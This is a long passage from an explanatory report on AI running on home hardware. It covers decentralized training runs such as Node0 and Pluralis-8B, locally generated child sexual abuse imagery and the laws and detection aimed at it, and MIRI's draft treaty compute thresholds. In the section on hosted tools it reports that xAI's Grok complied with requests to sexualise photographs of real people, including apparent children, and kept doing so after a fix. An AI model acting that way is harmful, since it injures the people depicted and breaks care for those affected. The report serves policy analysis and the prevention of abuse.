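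Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced. Pluralis-8B, a model that contributors trained over the internet in 2026, took about 60,000 steps. Extra machines can share the work of a single step, but they can't start the next one until that step is finished.

Some AI work does split easily across computers. *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, a company that builds decentralized computing networks, gives the example of Leela Zero, which learned Go by playing more than ten million games against itself. Volunteers' computers could play those games separately, much as INTELLECT-2's contributors could write answers separately.

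### Splitting a model by layers

DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model at every site, and training a 7.5-billion-parameter model takes about 120 gigabytes of memory, nearly four times what an RTX 5090 has. Pipeline parallelism removes the need for a full copy by giving each machine only a few layers, the same method that lets several Macs run one large model. During training, each machine sends its results to the machine holding the next layers and later sends gradients back to the one holding the previous layers.

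SWARM parallelism, a 2023 method, adapts this to unreliable machines. Several machines hold the same layers, and each can send its results to any machine that holds the next ones. Faster machines get more work, and if a machine disappears, others holding the same layers take over. SWARM parallelism trained a model with more than a billion parameters on cheap, mismatched GPUs.

Slow connections matter less as models get larger. Each token is represented inside a model by a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. Doubling the width doubles the data that passes between layers but quadruples the weights in each layer, and therefore the computation. The table shows one layer on an RTX 5090 running at 40% of its peak speed, with 4,096 tokens, 16-bit numbers and an upload speed of 100 megabits per second.

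| Width | Weights in the layer | Computing time | Sending time | Sending time with 100-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 50 million | 0.015 s | 2.7 s | 0.027 s |
| 4,096 | 201 million | 0.059 s | 5.4 s | 0.054 s |
| 8,192 | 805 million | 0.24 s | 10.7 s | 0.11 s |

Without compression, sending a batch takes about 180 times as long as computing it at the smallest width and 45 times as long at the largest, so larger models help, but not enough by themselves. With 100-fold compression, the card could send one batch while computing the next and lose little time at the two larger widths.

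### Compressing what passes between layers

Pluralis Research, a company that develops training methods for home hardware, achieves that 100-fold reduction by restricting what the layers can compute. Each layer adds its result to the numbers it receives, so the machines send each other the sum of all earlier layers' results. Pluralis makes every layer build its result from the same small set of patterns.

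Suppose the width is four and there are two patterns, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). The contribution (3, 3, 2, −2) is three times the first pattern plus twice the second, so the machine sends only 3 and 2. Two numbers still describe the sum however many layers add to it. Pluralis-8B has a width of 5,120 and uses about 51 patterns. Part of each token's starting numbers does not fit the patterns, but the receiving machine can look that part up.

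The receiver recovers the numbers exactly, but the restriction limits how the model can learn. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable weights, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion. In a test by Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis, a restricted model with about a billion parameters learned as well as a centrally trained one over 10,000 steps. They also compared Pluralis-8B with a centrally trained model, but that model had the same restriction, so the comparison does not measure how the restriction affects a larger model.

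Machines that hold the same layers also have to keep their weights in agreement. In Node0, Pluralis's first public run, they exchanged gradients after every step. To shrink the gradients, they approximated each large table of numbers by the product of two thin ones, as LoRA does, which cut the data for one layer from 800 megabytes to 12.5. In Pluralis-8B, each machine instead adjusted its own weights and, every 20 steps, averaged 5% of them with the others while training continued.

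### Node0

Node0 was a 7.5-billion-parameter language model that Pluralis opened to volunteers in September 2025. According to the joining instructions, Pluralis' *node0*, volunteers needed an NVIDIA card with 16 gigabytes of memory, 32 gigabytes of main memory and 80 gigabytes of disk space. They could leave and rejoin at any time, and could also take part with rented cloud machines.

Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that more than 1,700 consumer GPUs took part in Node0 over a little more than three weeks. They came from 303 active participants, almost six each on average, which suggests that some people ran or rented many machines. Many of their connections were slower than 100 megabits per second.

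Participants came and went constantly. A newcomer had to download 2.4 gigabytes for each layer, which takes four minutes at 80 megabits per second, and start over if it fell more than five rounds behind. Exchanges between machines often failed, and some machines averaged with only 10% of the others in their group. Pluralis let training continue with slightly different copies of the same layers, because repeating every failed exchange would have taken too long. Every five steps, the machines averaged some of their weights to bring the copies closer together. Pluralis removed any machine that failed two exchanges in a row.

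The model processed 36 billion tokens, and its loss fell to 2.75, close to that of a centrally trained model. This shows that the method works with unreliable machines. But the run used only about five tokens per parameter, a quarter of the usual rule of thumb, and about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, one thirty-seventh of INTELLECT-1's total.

Ten RTX 5090s in one room, running at 40% of their peak speed, would have been about as fast. They also would not have needed to split the model between them, since *LLMQ* can train a model of about this size on one gaming card. It can train a 32-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s. Most participants contributed little. Only 78 supplied more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, which an RTX 5090 can do in 80 minutes at full speed.

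### Node0's successor

Pluralis-8B was much faster, partly because Pluralis raised the entry requirements and supplied many of the machines itself.

| | Node0 | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | September 2025 | May–June 2026 |
| Minimum graphics memory | 16 GB | 24 GB |
| Minimum main memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Outside machines | more than 1,700 GPUs | 330, about 60 at a time |
| Training tokens | 36 billion | 500 billion |
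| Tokens per second | about 20,000 on average | about 170,000 once stable |
| Final loss | 2.75 | 2.41 |

Avraham and colleagues put Node0's efficiency at 63% of that of an H100 cluster, so about 25 H100s in a data centre would have matched its speed. Over the run, machines joined 669 times and dropped out 607 times. When many left at once about two-thirds of the way through, the loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps. In smaller tests, learning slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each exchange.

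Few of the contributors' machines look like home PCs. Gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and 5090, were in 55% of them, and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. By the end of the run the L40S was the most common model. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory and a 703-megabit download speed. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists homes, cloud companies and GPU rental marketplaces among the sources of contributors' hardware.

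Pluralis ran the first and last groups of layers entirely on its own machines and kept four more machines in each of the five middle groups. If those 20 machines were as fast as its others, outside contributors supplied about 44% of the pooled arithmetic speed.

Pluralis capped outside machines at about 60, and applicants from 404 of 612 internet addresses never got in. The run could have had more contributors, but each extra copy of a layer makes it harder to keep the copies in agreement. A larger model with more layers could use more machines. Still, the run drew applications from only 612 addresses, while 700,000 people joined Folding@home.

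The company's next run, Pluralis-13B, tested a new system for routing data in September 2026 and stopped after 62 billion tokens.

### Other attempts in 2026

BlockTrain, from the company Spheroid Labs, trains each block of layers separately, so the blocks don't need to exchange gradients. During training, each block receives the preceding text and the correct continuation with random noise added, and learns to recover the original continuation. Different blocks handle different amounts of noise. To write text, the trained model passes pure noise through the blocks in sequence.

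A worker needs only a few gigabytes of graphics memory, so almost any gaming card would have enough. But the experiments in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* used data-centre hardware and small models trained on Wikipedia text. The best reached a loss of 1.36 per byte, compared with about 1.32 for an ordinary model. In a simulation of slow connections, training worked as well as usual when 86% of updates arrived on time and clearly worse when 22% did. In a short run over the internet, three servers reduced the loss from 5.58 to 1.81. The paper's largest model, with 76 billion parameters, had random weights and was used only to test how fast such a network could run it.

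Some developers avoid simultaneous training. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a relay in which contributors take turns training a small mixture-of-experts model, each on their own GPU. This does not require fast connections, but adding contributors does not speed up training.

Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a more promising use of home hardware. Macs connected over the internet generate trial answers for reinforcement learning, and a data-centre GPU adjusts the weights. Generating answers often takes more than 90% of the time, and Macs have enough memory for large models. This still requires an already trained model and at least one data-centre chip.

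### Electricity

The table shows how gaming cards' higher power use affects the cost of training. It assumes that each chip draws its maximum power and reaches 40% of its peak speed, and that electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| For 10²¹ FLOP of training | RTX 5090 | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (kilowatt-hours) | 1,900 | 490 | 390 |
| Cost | $285 | $74 | $58 |

Pooling makes the comparison worse, because cards spend time waiting for data. Pluralis-8B's cards reached about 20% of their peak speed in the groups of layers open to contributors. If they drew full power at that speed, the RTX 5090's figure would double, but cards draw less power while waiting. Nobody seems to have measured the electricity use of a pooled run directly.

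Long replies that home computers need no special cooling, while cooling makes up what he estimates is about 40% of a data centre's operating costs, and that small sites can use cheap local power. But even if cooling doubled an H100's electricity consumption, the H100 would use about half as much as a gaming card for the same computation. His stronger point is that people already own their cards. Pluralis likewise argues that the only extra cost of using them is electricity. For an RTX 5090 that is about 9 cents an hour, while Chung and Du's estimate implies 65 cents an hour to rent one.

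### Faulty and dishonest participants

Some volunteers cheated even on SETI@home, where they had no money to gain. In training, a participant could save effort by sending random gradients, which would damage the model. Snewin describes Node0's protection as weak because it checked only that participants were running unmodified software.

Pluralis-8B had stricter controls. A central service tested each machine's hardware and connection, checked its software and issued a temporary pass, which the machine needed to exchange data with others. Pluralis could expel a participant by refusing to renew the pass. Only Pluralis's machines calculated the averages, so an unreliable contributor could not disrupt that step.

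These controls make the run depend on one company. Pluralis wants training to continue, if more slowly, when a government cuts off access to cloud GPUs. Pluralis-8B would not have met that goal, because the company's own machines, which held the first and last layers, were in a data centre. An authority could have stopped the run by shutting down those machines, without finding any of the contributors.

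### Volunteers and paid networks

Running an RTX 5090 for eight hours a day costs about $21 a month in electricity. Folding@home's volunteers paid such costs to help fight a disease. Volunteers have a less obvious reason to pay for training a language model, especially when companies give better ones away.

Gensyn argues that volunteering limits the size of a network because contributors bear all the costs. It calculates that the cluster that trained GPT-4 had nearly three times the peak speed of Folding@home, and the one that trained Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model about seven times. Networks that pay contributors have done better than volunteer ones. Covenant-72B, which rewarded its participants, did roughly eight times as much computation per day as Pluralis-8B.

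Bitcoin shows how much equipment people will run if they are paid to do so. Its miners compete to solve numerical puzzles, and the network rewards them with new coins. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the equipment and its infrastructure at about $30 billion by multiplying the network's speed by one mining company's cost per unit of speed. That sum would buy an AI data centre of roughly one gigawatt. Long estimates that Bitcoin used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, not far below the 20 gigawatts that all the gaming cards in the middle estimate would draw at full load.

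But Bitcoin's machines are specialised chips that cannot train neural networks, and miners mostly run them in large facilities with cheap electricity. Payment favours whoever has the most efficient equipment, which in AI means data-centre chips. Ethereum is a closer parallel to home training, since people mined it with ordinary graphics cards until 2022. Its miners could sell their coins at once, though, whereas a training network has nothing to sell until it produces a useful model. Long suggests starting with smaller specialised models, which could earn money or attract users along the way.

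### The disagreement over pooled training

Pluralis wants to pool hardware mainly for independence. Its paper *A Third Path* argues that open AI currently relies on companies choosing to give their weights away. A network that could train its own models would end that reliance. However, Pluralis also wants to keep any single participant from obtaining the complete weights, so that contributors can share the model's income, which means people could not download the model and run it on their own.

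Long went further in 2024 and predicted that decentralized networks could assemble far more computing power than any company, and so train the best models. That now looks unlikely for home hardware. All the gaming cards in the middle estimate equal about 14% of the world's AI chips, and no project has come close to recruiting most of those cards.

Nous Research and Prime Intellect make similar arguments for openness but have mostly used professional hardware. Willison (2024) thought that Nous's compression method, if it worked as advertised, could enable projects like SETI@home with thousands of home users. But Nous post-trained its Hermes 4.3 model over the internet on machines in data centres. Prime Intellect has had more success with work that machines can do separately, such as writing answers for INTELLECT-2. Its SYNTHETIC-2 project split models by layers to generate training data.

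Epoch AI agrees with the advocates that unreliable machines and mistrust between participants are solvable problems. Its main doubt is still whether enough computing power can be pooled. It expects companies that can afford data centres to keep using them because they are more efficient. But it thinks pooled training could produce larger open models than volunteers have today, and that rules enforced only at large data centres would not cover these models.

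## Image generators run at home and child sexual abuse material

Offenders run image generators on their own computers to make child sexual abuse material, often showing real children. This is the clearest documented harm from AI on private hardware, and it requires neither pooled computers nor a frontier model. Home hardware, published model weights and badly run online services all contribute to it, which matters for policy because a government can act on each of them differently.

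### Why image models reached home computers early

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, the software adds random noise to pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it over a few dozen steps, guided by a written description.

Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, had only about a billion parameters. At 16 bits its weights take up about 2 gigabytes, so they fit on almost any gaming card. GPT-3, from 2020, would have needed 350 gigabytes. One reason Stable Diffusion is so small is that it works on a compressed version of the picture. A 512 by 512 pixel image contains 786,432 colour values, but the model processes only 16,384 numbers, which a small separate network then expands into the full image.

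Image models also suit gaming cards because they depend less on memory bandwidth than language models do. A diffusion model works on the whole picture at once, so it reads its weights once per step instead of once per token. Its speed depends more on arithmetic, which gaming cards do quickly.

Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, call the arrival of open-source diffusion models in 2021–2022 a significant step-change because people with and without technical expertise could misuse them. Earlier tools could swap faces but could not produce a new scene from a description.

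### Checks that a local copy lacks

A hosted image generator runs on its operator's servers, so the operator can refuse a request, inspect the picture before showing it, keep a log that ties both to an account, and close the account. In the United States, online services must report apparent abuse material to a national clearing house when they become aware of it. According to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act*, British rules now require certain services that carry users' content to report such material to the National Crime Agency.

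A developer can supply a filter with a model's weights, but people who run the model on their own computers decide whether to use it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) notes that output filters make it harder to create sexual images of real people with closed models but are often ineffective for open ones. A hosted service can also fix a weak safeguard for all its users at once.

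### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds abuse material online and gets it removed. Its analysts can legally view the images, and they judge each one against UK law. For its first report on AI, in October 2023, the IWF studied a single dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. The analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be illegal and judged almost 3,000 to be criminal. The IWF repeated the exercise in 2024 and found more than 3,500 criminal images on the same forum.

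The charity's annual totals cover everything its analysts assess. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 8,029 criminal AI images and videos for 2025 and 15,036 for 2024 and 2025 combined. The table's figures for 2024 and for still images come from subtraction.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |

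The half-year figure for 2026 comes from *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), a report by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives a slightly lower count of 4,512 images for 2025, which explains the 40% increase in many headlines.

The number of videos grew far more than the total, which rose by only 15% from 2024 to 2025 because the number of still images fell by a third. The IWF's analysts think that offenders may have switched to video after developers released several open video models in 2025. The charity warns that its totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, so they are a poor measure of how much material exists. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* counts 4,586 AI images among 449,298 abuse images in 2025, or only about 1%.

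These counts record where an image turned up, so they are weak evidence of where someone made it. Analysts have found better evidence of local generation on offenders' forums. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice for offenders generating AI CSAM" (child sexual abuse material). On some dark-web forums, users advise one another against hosted generators, and moderators ban people who try them, because they fear that a company could identify users.

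Custom models are even stronger evidence that offenders run image generators at home. In December 2025 analysts found 202 of them on one forum, including some that reproduce the likeness of identified abuse victims. Offenders make them with LoRA, which produces a correction file that only works for someone who holds the original model's weights, so it can't be used with a closed service. The IWF says ordinary consumer computers are enough to make a custom model.

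However, committed offenders on hidden forums have more reason than most people to avoid a service that keeps logs. Computing reported in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images on internet reaching “tipping point”* that 99% of the AI material the IWF acted on in six months of 2024 was on the open web, and the people who posted it there may not share the forum users' habits.

### Counting downloadable deepfake models

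To measure the supply of custom models directly, Hawkins and his colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute collected public records from Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, for every model whose maker had labelled it as depicting a celebrity. They found almost 35,000 models, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each. The subjects ranged from world-famous performers to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

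The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models based on Stable Diffusion or on Flux, a newer family from Black Forest Labs. Of the 2,000 deepfake models they analysed in detail, 96% depicted identifiable women. Many descriptions indicated that the maker intended sexual images, although the site's terms forbade them. The number of new deepfake models grew faster after Flux came out in August 2024. A better open model therefore seems to have led quickly to more misuse, as the IWF's analysts suspect happened with video.

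Hawkins and colleagues show that there is a large market for tools that people can run without supervision. They did not generate any images, and download counts do not show how many people used a model or what they made. Some downloaders may have used rented servers. The study also mostly concerns adults. *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), a summary of the work, suggests that models for abuse material may also be spreading, but away from public sites.

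### Abuse made with hosted tools

If local hardware were the decisive factor, hosted tools would produce little of this material. The record of 2025 and 2026 contradicts that.

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's images that it had made about three million sexualised pictures in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. These figures can't be compared directly with the IWF's totals, because the Center counted sexualised pictures of many kinds, while the IWF counts only material its analysts have judged to be criminal. But even if only a small fraction of Grok's pictures were criminal, the number would be large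 compared with the 8,029 items in the IWF's count for a year.

Grok produced so much so quickly because its users didn't need a graphics card, software or skill. The IWF also reported in January 2026 finding criminal images of girls on a dark-web forum whose users said they had made them with Grok, so not every forum avoided hosted tools. The 2026 figures are also harder to interpret because some of the 6,310 images from the first half of the year may have come from Grok.

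Hosting did help once X was under pressure. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. X first limited image generation to paying users and then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. In the following weeks, Reuters reporters found that it still sometimes did. Even so, regulators could investigate a company that was able to change the tool for every user, and nobody has that control over a downloaded model.

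Smaller services cause harm that receives less attention. "Nudify" apps alter photographs to make people appear naked. The IWF describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of such apps, and investigators identified 11 boys as having made or shared the pictures. In 2025 its analysts also found companion chatbots that offered to generate criminal images during a conversation. Members of the public had found these services through advertisements on mainstream social media.

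British children are reporting more suspected fake sexual images. According to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, 420 reports to a removal service in the first half of 2026 concerned images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The figure includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI and doesn't identify the software used, but a classmate with a phone seems more likely to be responsible than a hobbyist with a graphics card.

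Hosted and local tools also overlap, because a nudify app can run an open-weight model on rented servers. Its operator needs published weights but not home hardware. Closing data centres would shut down such an app but would not affect the dark-web forums' tools. Never publishing the weights would have hindered both, but not a company that builds its own model with weak safeguards, as xAI did.

Home hardware therefore seems decisive for offenders who want custom images of particular victims without any company knowing. It matters much less for the larger number of people who misuse whatever tool is easiest to reach.

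### Cleaning the training data

Image generators learn from large collections of captioned pictures. One of the largest public ones, LAION-5B, is an index of billions of links and captions, and Stability AI used it for Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, compared entries in the index with records of known abuse images and worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection to confirm matches. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts validated 1,008.

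Fortune (2023) reported that researchers had previously thought image generators produced child sexual abuse material only by combining adult pornography with harmless photographs of children. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* showed that the models had also trained on images of actual abuse.

The older explanation, that generators combine concepts they learned separately, may still account for most of the ability. The suspected images were fewer than one in a million entries, and the IWF also describes generators as working this way. If so, removing known abuse images is right for the victims' sake but does little to make a model safe. A developer would have to keep sexual images and pictures of children out of the same training set, and someone with the weights could still restore the missing ability by fine-tuning. The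 precise technical knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out is probably harder to restore than the ability to draw a familiar kind of scene.

LAION withdrew the index within days of the discovery. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) reported that the index had returned with thousands of links removed. The removal may benefit future models, but it did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old version.

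### Removing models from hosting sites

In May 2025, a few weeks after the Oxford study appeared, Civitai committed to removing all models that depict real people. Hawkins and colleagues expected this to remove all of the roughly 35,000 such models they had counted.

Removal makes such models harder to find, which should deter casual users most, but it doesn't affect the 15 million earlier downloads. 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had already uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to another site. No study seems to have measured whether the removal led people to make fewer deepfakes. The policy never applied to the custom models on dark-web forums.

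### Laws against the tools

In Britain it was already a crime to make, possess or share AI-generated abuse images, but not to own a model built to make them. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", which can be a program, a file or a service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for. A government factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 explains that the law targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. An ordinary image generator on a home computer remains legal, even if it could produce child sexual abuse images. Hosting companies cannot be prosecuted if they did not know what a user had stored and remove it promptly once they find out.

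Parliament passed the act in April 2026, but only certain parts came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces. In late August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 as prospective, meaning not yet in force, so there is no record of prosecutions to judge it by. Separate new offences cover nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on those offences.

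Even once the law is in force, police will usually discover a custom model on a private computer only after seizing the machine for another reason. The law will probably serve mainly to add a charge in such cases and to make selling or sharing the models riskier. The factsheet mentions an anonymous web page with links to models of 128 named victims, and the people behind a page like that are easier to investigate than someone who never shares anything.

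Few other countries have gone as far. According to the IWF, no US federal law explicitly criminalises image generators made for abuse, and the EU was still negotiating a directive that would.

### United States v. Anderegg

American prosecutors can use the ordinary laws on child sexual abuse material when an image shows a real child, but have to rely on obscenity law when it is entirely synthetic. This is because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the Constitution protects some computer-generated images.

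*United States v. Anderegg* tests the limits of this approach. In May 2024 federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged a man with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of children that he had allegedly made with Stable Diffusion, and with sending obscene material to a boy under 16. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects having obscene material in one's own home. The judge let the other charges stand, and the government appealed the dismissal.

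The ruling concerned one defendant and does not bind other courts. It protected possession of such images but not production, and a person who generates them at home does both. The stricter laws would apply to images that use a real child's likeness.

The authorities learned of the defendant because Instagram reported his account for distributing the images. He had allegedly generated them on his own, where no company could see them, and no automatic check would have revealed them if he had kept them to himself.

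### Finding the images

Most detection works by matching. Police and charities keep databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and platforms compare each upload with them. This is fast and makes few mistakes, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint in the database until somebody finds and records it.

Britain's border checks have the same limitation. The 2026 act lets officers who reasonably suspect a traveller require that person to unlock their devices, and a scan then takes about 15 seconds. In trials with 44 devices, 70% yielded useful intelligence. But according to the factsheet, the scan finds only files already in the national database, so it would miss new AI images and the model that made them.

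Software that recognises unfamiliar abuse images can help, although it makes more errors. Investigators must separately work out whether an image is synthetic, because they need to know whether a child is in danger now. The IWF's analysts often recognise an image as artificial only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) also describes offenders claiming that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-generated.

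Recent British measures focus on sharing, when companies can still see some of the material. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes a duty on platforms to remove users as soon as they share abuse material. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that Ofcom has proposed tougher rules that also cover AI-generated images, with fines of up to 10% of a company's global revenue. Such rules can limit how far an image spreads and how often victims encounter it, but they do not stop people from making it.

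The remaining opportunity to intervene is before release, while the developer has the only copy. Testing whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material used to be legally risky in Britain, because a test that finds this ability creates an illegal image. The government has moved to let approved organisations such as the IWF run these tests. The IWF points out that companies still have no legal duty to test their models before deployment or to share the results.

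## A draft treaty and the computing power it leaves unmonitored

Testing a model before release only helps if its developer is willing to hold it back. Some campaigners want governments to act earlier, by controlling the chips used to train the most dangerous models. Any such rule needs a threshold below which people may own chips without reporting them. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction, proposed a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents per cluster.

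The number comes from a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a new technical body would coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and acknowledge that governments do not yet want such an agreement.

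### The limits on training and on chips

The draft sorts training runs by their total computation.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

In the monitored range, a developer would have to submit its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and use only training techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began. The technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

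Most of the decentralized runs described earlier would have needed this approval. Node0 used 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP and would not have needed it, but Pluralis-8B, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B each took between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to train. So did gpt-oss-20b, the OpenAI model that fits on a 16-gigabyte card. Marin's run used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have been illegal.

Small-scale fine-tuning at home would stay legal and unmonitored under the draft. When Chung and Du trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 7.3 hours on one RTX 5090, they used at most about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/1,800 of the amount that would trigger monitoring. People could also keep using all existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using published weights but feasible to stop them from making large changes.

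To support its rules on training, the draft treaty would require any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that inspectors can visit. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but might have to move them. A cluster can be a set of chips in one place, machines joined by fast links, or machines working together over any network. The 112 H100s used to train INTELLECT-1 would therefore have counted as one cluster, even though they were on three continents.

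### Why the limit is 16

If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, carries a closely related version of the treaty and explains the choice of 16. One reason is how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the training limits. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the calculation assumes that training achieves half of that:

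16 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At that speed, the cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. With 16-bit operations, both times would double. An unregistered cluster could enter the monitored range within a week or two, but a banned run would be impractical. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that a two-year training run would be longer than any before it and that inspectors might detect it.

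The limit is also meant to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find from their size and electricity use, and those with 10,000 probably are too. If Anyone Builds It is unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. Scher and colleagues estimate how soon governments could register clusters of each size:

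| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

Governments would register clusters of 16 to 10,000 chips at about the time each could finish a banned run. For the smallest clusters, this is much later than the treaty text allows, since it gives members 120 days to register everything above the limit. MIRI concedes that a limit of 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

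Earlier treaties have also left out activities because they were hard to detect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, did not cover underground nuclear tests.

### Whether a gaming card is an AI chip

The limit applies to "AI chips", which the draft defines as circuits designed primarily for AI computations. This seems to exclude gaming cards, but the definition also lists GPUs without qualification and says that hardware made for other purposes may count if people can effectively repurpose it for AI. The draft leaves a more precise definition to an unwritten annex.

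Speed does not cleanly separate AI chips from consumer hardware. MIRI puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That is about right for the fastest gaming cards but too low for typical ones, since an H100 has about 16 times the 16-bit speed of an RTX 5070. One contributor to the draft has said that top consumer cards are probably within a factor of ten of an H100. The contributor expected desktop cards sold for AI work to count as AI chips, and thought that controlling the best gaming cards would be tolerable but that banning laptops would be very costly or impossible.

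American export controls have dealt with the same question in two ways. Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a chip's intended market can matter as well as its speed. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* compares two NVIDIA cards that it gives the same performance score. NVIDIA could not ship the L4 data-centre card to China but could freely ship the RTX 4070 Ti gaming card.

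Gaming cards lose this exemption, however, at a score of 4,800. The score is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. An RTX 5090 scores about 6,700. TechNode's *Nvidia launches China-customized RTX 5090D with 29% reduction in AI performance* (2025) describes the RTX 5090D, the version NVIDIA made for China, which has the same memory and gaming specifications but slower AI arithmetic. Its advertised speed gives a score of 4,750.

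MIRI's draft uses the same score but does not explicitly exempt gaming products. Scher and colleagues say, however, that inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their specialised matrix-multiplication circuits and large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory in data-centre chips. Gaming cards have such circuits but use a different type of memory, which suggests that the draft would not cover them.

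Whether gaming cards count as AI chips matters more for future sales than for cards people already own. Under the draft, governments would track every new AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a registered cluster, and the coalition's council could limit how many are made each year. If gaming cards counted, ordinary shops could probably no longer sell them, and the compute floor would fall as old cards failed. If they did not count, companies could sell them freely in every member state, though the draft might still restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently.

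### How many consumer devices reach the limits

MIRI later found that a limit on computing speed alone was too weak against training spread over many small sites. It therefore added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the total for 16 H100s, in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026).

The table shows how many devices of one kind would exceed each limit, if they count as AI chips. The RTX 5090 figures use the speeds in HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, and those for the other gaming cards use NVIDIA's specifications.

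| Device | To exceed 16 H100-equivalents | To exceed 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 38 or 76 | 41 |
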